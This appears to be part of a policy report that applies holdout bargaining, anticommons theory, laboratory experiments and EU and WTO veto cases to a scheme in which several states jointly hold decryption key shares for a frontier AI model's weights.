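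The requester makes every state the same single offer, payable only if all nine accept. Its best offer is $6 million each. Each state has a 60% chance of accepting, so the chance that all nine accept is 0.6^9, or about 1%. Offering $9.5 million each would raise that chance to 63%, but the total of $85.5 million is more than the model is worth.

This can happen even if none of the nine is a holdout. But a government that faces no opposition can claim that consent would cost it $9 million, and the requester can't tell that the claim is false.

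### Holdouts in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying people to play landowners and developers. The developer needs several plots and earns nothing unless it buys them all, just as a requester gets nothing without a quorum.

*An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that holding out was common under every set of rules and raised the average earnings of those who did it. The experiment's six versions varied the bargaining rules, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Both sides opened more aggressively when they knew they would have several rounds, and less aggressively when delay cost them money. They eventually closed nearly all the deals when they had several rounds.

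In most later experiments, holding out delayed deals more often than it destroyed them. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, report that assembly failed 9.8% of the time on average in earlier studies. The figure ranged from zero to 59.4%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. They point out that a seller profits from holding out only if the sale eventually goes through, which gives the seller a reason to keep negotiating.

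In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) tested the effect of payment terms, among other things. A buyer needed all four units held by four sellers and had 12 minutes to acquire them, and the players could message each other. In some versions, the buyer's contracts took effect only if all four sellers signed. Holding out caused large losses. These contingent contracts helped the players reach agreement but did not make buyers significantly better off. That is roughly what the sequential model predicts, since payment on unlocking protects the requester from losing its money but doesn't increase its share of a successful deal.

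The messages suggest that the players understood the value of going last. When sellers discussed a joint strategy, they wrote mostly about the order in which they would sell, especially who would go last, according to Collins and Isaac's analysis in their online appendix. Sellers also colluded more under contingent contracts, perhaps because those contracts made it easier to share the earnings equally. But the conversations had little effect on buyers' earnings, and going last had brought no advantage in the experiment by Swope and colleagues.

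A requester could also pay part of the price at signature and the rest on unlocking. *Land Aggregation Using Contingent and Guaranteed Payments* (Zillante, Schwarz and Read, 2014) compared such combined offers with purely contingent ones. Developers assembled the land faster with contingent offers but earned more with combined offers. However, delay itself did not reduce earnings in the experiment. For a model that loses a sixth of its value in a month, contingent offers might well be more profitable.

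Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with a recent variation on the contingent contract, in which owners who agree to sell receive a bonus if too few others agree. Under an ordinary contingent contract, an owner who expects the project to fail gains nothing by signing, so everyone may refuse because they expect the others to refuse. The bonus gives such an owner a reason to sign, and the experiment found that it can reduce the holdout problem. Canada could offer a small payment to each state that consents to a request if the request then falls short of the quorum. The danger is that a state might consent while hoping that the request fails.

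The buyer may be as much to blame for a failed deal as the sellers. In *Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter (2016) recruited 150 students and had each buyer negotiate for up to five rounds with two sellers, who owned one plot each. Each round of delay cost each player 5% of their earnings. The two plots together were worth 100 to 250 points to the buyer, and each was worth 50 to 100 to its owner. The players knew only their own values, and in about a third of the negotiations the plots were worth more to the sellers than to the buyer.

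Sellers turned down a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases. Buyers were stingy more often, with 60% of their final offers below the amount that theory recommended for an opening offer. Of the 32 negotiations in which a sale would have created value, 23 ended in a sale. In four of the nine failures, neither seller had rejected a profitable offer, so the buyer had offered too little. A requester that blames a holdout for failed talks may also have offered too little.

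In another version of that experiment, the buyer could instead buy a single substitute plot worth 80% as much. This resembles a requester that can fall back on a somewhat weaker model, except that the substitute plot also had an owner who wanted payment. Sellers of the original plots now rejected profitable offers in only 6.7% of cases, and the share of the possible gains that the players lost fell from 18.1% to 11.5%. (The accepted journal version of Winn and McCarter puts the second figure at 10.1%.)

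Buyers' final offers averaged 69.5 points without the substitute and 70.1 with it, so it did not lower the price in the way the bargaining model predicts. The substitute seems to have made sellers more willing to accept, and buyers less afraid of spending so much on one plot that they had too little left for the other.

### How far students resemble states

Students in Winn and McCarter's experiment earned about $16 each from bargaining, plus $7 for turning up. They were matched with new partners in every round, so nobody could reward or punish anyone for earlier behaviour. Allied governments deal with each other for decades on many subjects, so retaliation and reputation should make them more reluctant than the students to hold out over small requests.

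Governments can also bargain harder than the students who play land sellers in laboratory experiments. A minister can say that parliament would never approve consent for less than a certain concession, and may even arrange for parliament to say so. Ministers gain votes by standing up to foreigners, whereas a student who turns down a good offer only loses money. A government may also have to decide whether the other parties might use the weights to build a weapon, a concern no seller in the experiments has faced.

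The design of the experiments may also exaggerate holding out. Winn and McCarter note that in most of the earlier experiments, sellers had a cost of selling and no benefit from keeping the plot, so they could earn money only by getting a high price. Most of the experiments described above also had only two to four sellers, whereas a requester under a 9-of-9 rule must deal with eight or nine states.

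Isaac and Kitchens (2022), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, warn that even small changes in procedure or the choice of subjects raise doubts about whether a result holds elsewhere. They also summarise Javier Portillo's survey of land-assembly experiments, which found that many researchers had created conditions that produced holdouts. The behaviour appeared under many different rules, which is reassuring, but the researchers were looking for those conditions. Their results show that people hold out when they gain from it, but don't show how often states would be in that position.

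Delay is probably the laboratory finding that matters most for AI models. When a sale was worthwhile, Winn and McCarter's players took 3.75 rounds on average, and each extra round cost them 5%. If diplomats needed a month for each round and open-weight models were six months behind, a 2.75-month delay would lose 46% of the model's value, even if every state eventually agreed.

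## The anticommons: many vetoes and an underused model

A custody project that lasts for years would receive many requests, and every state whose consent is necessary could charge for each request. Even small charges add up, and some requesters will stop asking. Economists have studied this kind of loss since the late 1990s under the name "anticommons".

### Empty shops in Moscow

After 1990, kiosks spread along Moscow's streets while many of the buildings beside them stood empty. In a 1998 article, the legal scholar Michael Heller explained that anyone who wanted to use one of the buildings needed the agreement of several bodies, any of which could refuse. Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, in *Symmetry and Asymmetry in Property*, list the mafia and local, regional and federal agencies among these bodies. Buchanan and Yoon (2000) took Heller's article as their starting point in *Symmetric Tragedies*.

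Heller called this a tragedy of the anticommons, in which several owners can each exclude everyone else from a resource, so they underuse it. He named it by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which many people can use a resource and none can exclude the others, so they overuse it, as fishing fleets do in the open sea. Encrypted model weights under a 9-of-9 rule are an anticommons.

Underuse is harder to notice than overuse. Heller observes in a later essay, *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, that innovators don't advertise the cures they abandon. A custody project would have the same difficulty, because its records would list the requests that a state refused but not those that nobody thought worth making.

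### When each gatekeeper sets its own price

Buchanan and Yoon turned Heller's idea into a pricing model. They imagine a car park where drivers need both a green permit and a red one, sold by two different people who set their prices independently.

The same model works for key shares. Suppose a project receives 100 requests a year, with values spread evenly between zero and $1 million. Each of n gatekeepers charges the same fee for every request, because it can't tell what a particular request is worth. If we measure money in millions of dollars, a request goes ahead when its value exceeds the total price P, so the fraction that goes ahead is

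Q = 1 − P

Suppose the other gatekeepers charge S between them. A gatekeeper that charges p earns p × (1 − S − p) per request received, which is largest at p = (1 − S)/2. If all n gatekeepers charge the same fee, then S = (n − 1)p. Substituting this gives 2p = 1 − (n − 1)p, and therefore

p = 1/(n + 1)

The total price is n/(n + 1), use is 1/(n + 1), and total revenue is n/(n + 1)².

| Gatekeepers | Fee charged by each | Total price | Use | Total revenue |
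|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A single gatekeeper would charge $500,000 per request, and 50 requests would go ahead, earning it $25 million a year. Nine gatekeepers would each charge only $100,000, but at a total of $900,000 per request, only ten requests would go ahead and each gatekeeper would earn $1 million. If the nine agreed on a joint price of $500,000 and divided the proceeds, each would earn $2.8 million and 50 requests would go ahead.

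The nine states earn less than they could because each ignores how its fee reduces the others' revenue. Suppose they start with the joint price, so that each charges about $55,600. If one state adds $10,000 to its fee, one of the 50 requests drops out. That state earns $10,000 more on each of the other 49 and loses one fee, for a gain of about $434,000. The other eight states each lose one fee, or about $444,000 in total. Every state has the same reason to raise its fee until the total reaches $900,000. At that point no state gains by cutting its fee alone, because at $90,000 it would sell 11 consents for $990,000 instead of ten for $1 million.

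Parisi and colleagues note that joint owners of a property have less of this problem, even if each can veto its sale. They divide the proceeds in fixed proportions, so no owner can raise their own share of the price at the others' expense.

### Which uses disappear first

With nine gatekeepers, only requests worth more than $900,000 succeed. A government looking for flaws in its power grid might be able to pay that much, but a university team testing the AI model for deceptive behaviour probably couldn't, even if its results would be useful to all nine states. In the anticommons model, access depends on how much the requester can pay, and academic researchers usually have small budgets and produce benefits for other people.

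Even if the states waived their fees for researchers, asking nine governments for permission would still be expensive. If each application took $20,000 of staff time, each request would cost $180,000, and applicants would drop 18 of the 100 requests.

Members can also make a shared model useless even when they aren't seeking payment. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses AI systems that several stakeholders control together, for instance by requiring a password from each. It warns that the stakeholders must not shut down their parts so often that the system becomes "useless and hence not worth sharing". This might happen if, for example, many of them doubted that the system was working correctly.

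States may anticipate this before they build anything. All 100 requests would be worth $50 million a year, but the ten that would still go ahead with nine separate fees are worth $9.5 million. A government that expects the lower figure has much less reason to help pay for the model, and more reason to build its own or rely on an ally's.

### Asking prices in experiments

Depoorter and Vanneste (2006), in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, tested whether owners ask for more when a buyer can't do without their part of a resource. Students at Ghent University imagined that they owned one of five parts, each with a market value of $50. When the buyer needed any two parts, the students asked an average of $65 for theirs. The average rose to $70 when the buyer needed three parts, $76 for four and $100 for all five.

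Other students learned how much profit the buyer would make from combining all five parts. For profits between $300 and $10,000, each student asked for about a quarter of the profit. Even a fifth each would have left the buyer with nothing, so the buyer would have lost money at these prices. When the profit was $10,000, the five asking prices added up to $12,300 on average.

The students did not adjust enough for risk. When there was only a 10% chance of making the profit, each asked for an average of 14% of the full amount, so the five prices together came to about seven times the expected profit. This is a bad sign for requests such as Canada's work on power grids, because a search for software flaws may find nothing. However, the students named only opening prices in a questionnaire, and bargaining might have brought these down. Depoorter and Vanneste expect that high opening prices would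 still lengthen negotiations and discourage some buyers from starting.

People also seem less restrained when they charge for permission than when they take from a shared resource. In *From "Tragedy" to "Disaster"*, Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues (2006) gave 258 students hypothetical scenarios about a forest or an oil well with five co-owners. Some students set a price for letting another owner use part of it, while others decided how much to take for themselves. Both groups saw the same table of risks, in which amounts up to €10,000 were safe and every further €5,000 reduced the chance of a sale, or of the resource recovering, by ten percentage points.

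Students who sold permission asked for €27,000 to €29,000 on average, while those who took from the resource took just under €18,000. The high prices were close to €30,000, which gave the highest expected income if a student assumed that the table applied to their own price alone. The students who took from the resource held back more, although they could have kept whatever they took. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that people who overuse a commons know they are harming others, whereas people who charge a high price think they are only exercising a right. A government might well think of its key share in the same way.

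### Why patents blocked less research than predicted

The best-known real-world test of the theory comes from medicine. In 1998 Heller and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg warned that too many patents on early discoveries could prevent companies from developing drugs, because a developer would need a licence from every patent owner. Eisenberg (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* and found fewer problems than the early controversies had suggested.

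One of the surveys covered 414 American biomedical researchers in universities, government and non-profit laboratories. About 1% had changed or significantly delayed their research because of patents, and none had abandoned a line of research. Most ignored patents, and only 5% regularly checked for them. Patent owners rarely found it worthwhile to sue academics.

The same researchers had more trouble obtaining physical materials from other laboratories, and 19% said their most recent request had been turned down. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, likewise found that scientists seldom exclude others through patents, and do so more easily by keeping secrets or withholding materials.

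Eisenberg attributes the difference to who must act first. A patent owner must find infringers and sue them, so high costs protect users whose work is worth little to the owner. Someone who needs another laboratory's materials must ask for them, so high costs hurt those same users. When DuPont offered patented cancer-prone mice on terms that many researchers disliked, some scientists made their own mice and ignored the patent.

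Canada can't ignore a missing key share. Custody of encrypted weights therefore resembles the exchange of materials much more than it resembles patents, and the reassuring patent surveys say little about it. Even the figures for materials may be too optimistic, because each request went to one laboratory. If nine suppliers each refused 19% of requests independently, only 15% of requests would get past all nine. (Allied states may of course be more generous than rival scientists.)

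The patent surveys may also miss some of the damage. Most covered academic scientists, whereas Heller and Eisenberg were more worried about companies that develop products. In interviews, industry lawyers in the United States and Australia reported that firms check for patents early and avoid projects that would need too many licences. Nobody counts these projects as blocked because they never start.

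In a separate survey of 132 directors of American genetic-testing laboratories, 53% had decided not to develop a new test because of a patent or licence. Eisenberg points out that it isn't clear how much of this effect came from having many patent owners and how much from a single owner who refused to deal.

### How far the model fits a group of states

The pricing model assumes that gatekeepers care only about their own revenue, but key-holders would usually care about the results too. Suppose each use of the weights benefits every gatekeeper by b. Each then maximises (p + b) × (1 − P), and the fee falls from 1/(n + 1) to (1 − b)/(n + 1). If b is $100,000 and there are nine gatekeepers, each charges $90,000 and 19 requests go ahead instead of ten. The other 81 requests would also have benefited everyone, but they are still priced out because each state counts its own $100,000 benefit and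 ignores the same benefit to the other eight.

States can also talk to each other. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that the owners and users in their model could all gain by making a contract, but assume that something prevents this. That assumption is less plausible for nine allied governments than for the agencies and would-be shopkeepers of Moscow. Heller writes that close-knit groups of owners can sometimes organise to overcome an anticommons. The key-holders could agree on one list of fees, or on free access for certain kinds of research.

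If the states bargain over each request separately, they can charge less for the less valuable ones, which a fixed fee can't do. But requesters would understate the value of their requests, and separate bargaining takes time that a small research project may not have. A general agreement covering a whole class of uses seems more promising, although each state could then hold out over the agreement itself.

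Key-holders might impose conditions more often than fees. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that needs permits from two agencies, one for fire safety and the other for hygiene. Each agency cares about its own standards but also wants some restaurants to open. When the agencies set their requirements separately, the combined burden is heavier than either would choose if they worked together. Similarly, one key-holder might demand an inspector in the data centre, another might limit the length of each session, and a third might demand the right to see the results. Each condition could be reasonable on its own, but together they could make the request not worth pursuing. Conditions may also waste more than fees do, because someone at least receives a fee.

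Some refusals have nothing to do with price. Buchanan and Yoon mention the "genuine zealot", who may not respond to offers of compensation. A government that opposes a use of AI on principle would reduce use of the model, and no agreement on fees could reverse the reduction.

The anticommons model fits least well when the quorum is below n, because no single state then has a veto. If all nine states are willing under a 6-of-9 rule, the requester can choose the six cheapest, and competition should push fees towards zero. If only six are willing, the requester needs all of them, so their shares are again complements, and the formula for six gatekeepers predicts that one request in seven goes ahead. The students in Depoorter and Vanneste's experiment asked for less when the buyer had alternatives, but still more than the market price.

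### When consent is too easy

The analysis so far has assumed that every request is worth granting. But each session carries some risk that the weights will leak or that the requester will misuse them, and the other members would bear much of the harm. If consent were automatic, requesters would have little reason to consider that harm and would overuse the AI model, as people overuse a commons.

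Suppose each session causes a certain amount of harm on average, spread equally across the nine states. The table shows the net value of a year's requests, in millions of dollars, under three ways of handling them. In the last column, nine gatekeepers set separate fees, and each considers only its own ninth of the harm.

| Average harm per session | Only worthwhile requests go ahead | All requests go ahead | Nine separate gatekeepers |
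|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 9.5 |
| $300,000 | 24.5 | 20 | 4.7 |
| $600,000 | 8 | −10 | 1.5 |

With harm of $300,000 per session, automatic consent is much better than nine separate vetoes, even though 30 of the 100 requests do more harm than good. The ranking changes when the average harm reaches about $470,000, which is close to the average value of a request. The better rule therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, and nobody can estimate the harm from a leak with much confidence.

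Vanneste and colleagues conclude that if people can't divide a resource into private property, free use may be better than mutual vetoes. Their example is a garden shared by the owners of flats. The advice suits model weights less well, because a garden can recover from overuse but nobody can recall weights after a leak.

Some owners create an anticommons on purpose. Parisi and colleagues describe nature clubs that buy large estates and divide them among their members into plots too small to develop, so that the land stays wild. Splitting a decryption key among states has a similar purpose. One owner can divide an estate, but reassembling it requires the consent of everyone who holds a plot, even if a fire has destroyed the wildlife the division was meant to protect. Likewise, states that chose a 9-of-9 rule because they feared a leak would need all nine shares to move to a lower quorum later,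 including the share of any state that had come to profit from its veto.

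## Vetoes and concessions under EU unanimity

European Union members also hold vetoes that they can abolish only unanimously. The 27 governments have used these vetoes for many years under close press attention, and reporters have often worked out what a vetoing government wanted in return.

### Which decisions need all 27 members

About 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, *The unanimity trap*, 2026). A qualified majority usually requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Unanimity still applies to foreign and security policy, defence, the admission of new members, treaty changes and parts of the budget. The EU's seven-year spending plan, the multiannual financial framework, can change only if every government agrees.

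A government that dislikes a decision can abstain without vetoing it. In foreign policy, it can also use constructive abstention, which means adding a formal declaration to its abstention under Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union. It then need not apply the decision but accepts that the decision commits the EU. The decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the EU's population.

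A state that constructively abstains can lose its say in later decisions. In 2024 the EU was preparing to buy arms for Ukraine with profits from frozen Russian assets, through a fund called the European Peace Facility. Hungary had constructively abstained on one of the underlying decisions, so the committee that runs the fund ruled that Hungary couldn't vote on who would get the first instalment, which went to Ukraine's armed forces. Hungary sued, and the General Court found that it had no jurisdiction over this foreign-policy decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

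Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, stood aside informally at a summit in December 2023 by leaving the room for what became known as a coffee break. In his absence, the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine.

If some states don't want to take part at all, at least nine others can go ahead without them through enhanced cooperation. The states outside it normally contribute only to its administrative costs. Their opt-out covers only that measure, and they keep their vetoes over everything else that needs unanimity.

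### 48 public vetoes, and the ones nobody counted

In *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*, the political scientist Michal Ovádek keeps a running list of every publicly reported case since June 2011 in which a member state blocked joint action, even temporarily, by opposing a measure that needed unanimity. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that the total had reached 48 by March 2026. Hungary accounted for 21, Poland for seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria for two each.

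That is only about three vetoes a year among 27 governments, but the pace has increased. In a blog post, Ovádek (2025) put Hungary's total at 18 in March 2025, nine of them since October 2023. Ovádek warns that part of any such rise may reflect changes in what journalists report, and that the EU now issues more foreign-policy statements for members to block.

The count misses much of the bargaining. A government that threatens a veto and gets what it wants never has to cast one, so the most successful holdouts are not counted. Neither are disputes that the states settle in private. Some issues never reach a vote because everyone knows the outcome. Greece, for example, held up membership talks with its northern neighbour for over a decade in a dispute about the name Macedonia. If one government is certain to veto a measure, others that dislike the measure can stay silent and let that government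 take the blame.

Officials also weaken proposals before anyone objects. Human Rights Watch complains in *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) that the EU's diplomatic service tends to draft unambitious statements because it fears vetoes. Requesters in a custody project might similarly ask for a week with the model when they need a month.

In other respects the list makes holdouts look more common than they are. It includes repeated vetoes on the same issue and counts a blocked press statement the same as a blocked tax law. It also includes sincere objections, which the treaties provide no formal way to distinguish from leverage (Euronews, 2026). The list doesn't show how many unanimous decisions passed without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate how often a state with a veto will hold out.

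### The €10 billion released in December 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had been withholding money from Hungary, partly because of concerns about the independence of its judges. The best-known suspected payment came on 13 December 2023, just before the coffee break, when the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence. This made the country eligible for about €10.2 billion. Agence Europe's *European Commission releases €10.2 billion in cohesion funds to Hungary* reports that the Commission said it based the decision on an "in-depth" assessment of measures Hungary had taken.

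Orbán had long opposed membership talks with Ukraine and was also threatening to veto €50 billion in aid. A day after the Commission released the funds to Hungary, he let the talks go ahead. The Associated Press (2024) reported that members of the European Parliament from several groups called those funds a bargaining chip, and that the Commission denied any trade-off.

Parliament took the Commission to court in March 2024. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the court, proposed annulling the release, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that Ćapeta found Hungary had not met all the conditions. Her opinion isn't binding, though judges usually follow such opinions.

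Even a judgment against the Commission wouldn't prove that it had made a deal, because the case is about whether Hungary qualified for the money. The Commission could have misjudged Hungary's reforms without wanting anything in return. But the Commission's denial isn't strong evidence that there was no deal. The political scientist Patrick Müller told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary tries to hide the link between its vetoes and its demands. Admitting the link would increase a government's legal and political risks, and whoever pays has similar reasons to deny it.

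If the release was a payment, the other states got only part of what they wanted in return. Orbán still blocked the €50 billion at that summit and agreed to it only in February 2024.

### How Hungary blocked a loan it had agreed to

In December 2025 Ukraine was running short of money for the next two years. The Commission told the EU's leaders that they could either borrow on the financial markets to help or make a loan based on Russian assets, which the EU had immobilised for the long term a week earlier. They chose to borrow €90 billion. The conclusions of the European Council (2025), where the leaders meet, exempt the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia from any financial obligation for the loan. Agence Europe's *Unanimous agreement by EU27 to grant Ukraine a €90 billion loan* reported that all 27 leaders agreed to this.

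The exemption relied on enhanced cooperation, so the other 24 states could adopt the loan on their own. But lenders wanted a guarantee, which the EU planned to provide from the "headroom" in its budget. Headroom is the gap between the most the EU can ask members to contribute and what it plans to spend. Using it for this loan required amending the multiannual financial framework. Von der Leyen told reporters that the deal rested on a unanimous agreement to make that amendment (*Statement by President von der Leyen at the European Council press conference*, 2025).

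| Step | Whose agreement it needed | What Hungary did |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement, December 2025 | All 27 states | Agreed, with an exemption from the cost |
| The loan itself, February 2026 | The 24 participating states and the European Parliament | Stayed out |
| Budget amendment for the guarantee | All 27 states | Blocked it from February to April 2026 |

Between the first step and the last, Hungary held up the loan over an unrelated dispute. In late January a Russian strike hit a pumping station at Brody in Ukraine and stopped Russian oil from reaching Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline. Orbán's government accused Ukraine of endangering Hungary's energy supply and in February refused to pass the budget amendment until the oil flowed again. Other leaders called this blackmail. They were particularly angry because Orbán had already endorsed the loan and secured an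 opt-out, according to *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026).

At a March summit, 25 leaders backed a text with the first payment expected by the beginning of April, according to Ukrinform's *Results of discussions on Ukraine at European Council*. Hungary kept blocking, and April began without a payment. Orbán then lost that month's parliamentary election to Péter Magyar. On 21 April Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announced that the pipeline was ready to operate. The oil was flowing again on the 22nd, the day the member states' ambassadors approved the loan package. The amendment passed on the 23rd without objection.

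Hungary's position was close to that of the last key-holder who neither gains nor loses if the model runs. It paid nothing towards the loan, and its consent in December suggests that it found the loan politically acceptable. Ukraine was also holding something back, because it refused to let outside observers, including EU representatives, inspect the damaged pumping station. OSW's *Oil for a loan*, an analysis by a research centre in Warsaw, notes doubts about how badly the strike had damaged the station and how quickly Ukraine was repairing it. Many Ukrainians wanted the oil transit to end for good because it helps pay for Russia's war, and OSW thinks the government was trying to use the damage to achieve this.

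Time was on Hungary's side. Without the loan, Ukraine risked running out of money as early as June.

### Did the oil or the election end the veto?

OSW calls the return of the oil the direct reason for Hungary's decision, and the order of events supports this. Orbán's outgoing government kept the veto in place after losing the election and lifted it when the oil came back. Because that government lifted the veto itself, the arrival of a friendlier one can't explain the decision.

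The election probably mattered in other ways. Orbán had campaigned on the quarrel over the pipeline, which could win him no more seats after the vote. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that governments often use vetoes close to national elections to show voters that they are standing up to Brussels. Cyprus, which was chairing the EU's ministerial meetings, put the loan on the ambassadors' agenda even before Zelenskyy announced the repair. This suggests diplomats already expected Orbán's defeat to break the deadlock.

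The result also left Ukraine with less to gain by waiting. While Orbán was facing defeat, Ukraine could hope that the next government would drop the demand. But Magyar also pledged to keep importing the oil. OSW concludes that the Ukrainian leadership most likely saw no point in delaying any longer, and that the timing of the restart was deliberate.

Hungary seems to have dropped its veto because the oil came back, and the election seems to have brought the oil back sooner. If Orbán had won, Ukraine might still have reopened the pipeline when its money ran low, perhaps several weeks later. If the oil had stayed off, Magyar would have inherited the dispute, and he would have wanted the fuel as much as Orbán did but been less interested in a fight with Ukraine. It's hard to say from a single case what would have happened then.

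The change of government seems to have had limited effects. Orbán had also stopped the EU from reimbursing states that bought equipment for Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* reports that this money remained blocked after the election because of differences of opinion. When the EU proposed another loan in November, Hungary under Magyar again declined to help pay for it.

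### More opt-outs in November 2026

The Commission proposed that loan on 18 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027* (2026) reports that it would provide up to €45 billion for 2027, including up to €25 billion in military aid. This is in addition to the €45 billion that the earlier loan reserved for the same year. The structure had the same weakness as before. Eyal's *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that the loan itself could pass with 24 states, but its guarantee needed all 27.

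This time four states wanted to stay out. EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026) lists Slovakia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. Their reasons differed:

- Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, argued that the money wasn't really a loan, because Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations.
- Magyar said that Hungary's budget was too weak to pay for more than humanitarian aid.
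- The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained that the EU's next long-term budget would leave his country €3.2 billion worse off, and wouldn't approve another loan until he got the money back.
- Bulgaria changed its position on the day of the summit and joined, but refused to pay for weapons or ammunition, according to Euronews' *After initial reluctance, Bulgaria will join €45 billion Ukraine loan* (2026). It also wanted its contribution to focus on parts of Ukraine with a Bulgarian minority, as B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026) reported.

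Babiš's demand is the clearest holdout of the four, because it names a price on another matter.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, responded with his own veto threat, saying Germany would not approve the EU's €1.78 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034 unless every member helped to finance Ukraine. Under the bargaining model, this should have reduced what the four holdouts demanded in return for their consent, because they all receive more from the EU budget than they pay in, while Germany is the largest contributor.

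So far the threat hasn't worked. Fico called it blackmail, Babiš called it absurd, and the summit of 26 and 27 November ended without agreement on the loan or the budget. Eyal considers Merz's condition, rather than the holdouts, the immediate cause of the failure. The condition tied a loan that 24 states could adopt to a budget that any of the 27 could block. The leaders plan to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026).

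The dispute also shows how an opt-out can spread. According to EUalive, the earlier exemption made new ones politically difficult to refuse, although the largest contributors found them unacceptable. Each exemption also makes the next one more attractive, because the remaining states must pay more. Suppose nine states share $900 million a year in running costs for an AI model, at $100 million each. If three get an exemption, the other six pay $150 million each. If a fourth follows, the remaining five pay $180 million each.

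### What this means for shared keys

Enhanced cooperation let 24 states make the loan without Hungary, but they still needed Hungary's vote for the guarantee. A custody agreement could repeat this mistake by allowing any six of nine states to unlock the weights but requiring all nine to approve a new data centre, a software update or a fresh set of key shares. Every member would regain a veto once the project needed one of these.

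The more unanimous votes a process involves, the more likely a veto becomes. Ukraine's path to EU membership involves over 100 of them, according to OSW's *Hungary hardens its stance* (2025). If each of 100 votes independently had a 1% chance of a veto, the chance of at least one veto would be 63%. The Finnish research institute FIIA argues that the EU's system offers so many opportunities for veto threats that the other members can't overcome or bypass them all.

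A promise to consent is also less reliable than a key share that has already arrived. Orbán agreed to the loan in December, before the strike on the pumping station. By February he had a new grievance and could still withhold his vote. If Canada spends two months preparing a data centre because five states have promised to consent, any of them can develop a new grievance in that time and withhold its key share.

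Hungary's exemption may have made this easier. It protected Hungary from the cost of the loan but gave it no benefit if the loan went ahead, so Hungary would lose no money by blocking it. A concession received only when the model runs, such as access to the results, would give the key-holder a reason to keep its promise.

In the pipeline dispute, the 24 lending states wanted Hungary's consent, but only Ukraine, which isn't an EU member, could turn the oil back on. The bargaining model left out this complication. A key-holder could likewise ask for something the requester doesn't control. In return for letting Canada examine power-grid software, the key-holder might want a favour from the company that wrote the software or from a country that uses it. Canada would then have to persuade that company or country, which could hold out too.

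### Where the comparison breaks down

EU members have far more to trade than the partners in a single AI project. They may be negotiating over budgets, sanctions, farm subsidies and new members at the same time, so a holdout can ask for many things and the others have many ways to punish it. FIIA reports that when key member states pushed back forcefully, they repeatedly persuaded Hungary to withdraw its vetoes. Canada and New Zealand have fewer open negotiations with each other, so the concessions and threats would probably be smaller.

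EU states can also act outside the EU framework. If Hungary blocks a joint loan to Ukraine, the other governments can lend separately, though probably at greater cost. By contrast, five key-holders under a 6-of-9 rule can't unlock the weights without a sixth.

Courts can review some EU bargains, whereas a custody treaty would have to create its own tribunal or do without one. But court review is slow. More than two years passed between the release of Hungary's money and the advocate general's opinion on whether the release was lawful. A tribunal that took as long to decide on a key-holder's refusal would rule after open-weight models had overtaken the one in custody. In the Peace Facility case, the judges found that they had no jurisdiction. The same might happen in a dispute over an AI model if a treaty treated it as a matter of national security.

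A split key also leaves governments less room to save face. Orbán could oppose Ukraine's membership talks in public and then let them begin by leaving the room. A government whose key share is needed can't allow a request to succeed just by being absent. It has to send the share, and may have to explain to its voters why it helped with something it had promised to oppose.

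## Vetoes and concessions under WTO consensus

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate trade rules and settle disputes over them. Any member can stop almost any decision by objecting, and India and the United States have both done so for years on matters that most other members supported. A government that wants to concede without losing face can stay away from the meeting and let the decision pass.

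### Silence counts as consent

Under the WTO's founding agreement, members are to decide by consensus. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) quotes a footnote under which they reach consensus if no member present "formally objects to the proposed decision". Members that are absent, undecided or mildly opposed therefore don't prevent a decision, whereas unanimity would require every member to say yes.

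The same agreement lets members vote when they can't reach consensus, but they hardly ever do. South Centre's *WTO Reform Framing Challenges in the Facilitator led Process* (2025) records only one occasion, a postal ballot in 1995 on Ecuador's membership and some waivers, and by then members had already reached consensus. In 1999 members couldn't agree on a new director-general, and some called for a vote. The others refused because they feared that voting on this would lead to votes on bigger questions, as Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025) recount in *On the Rocks*.

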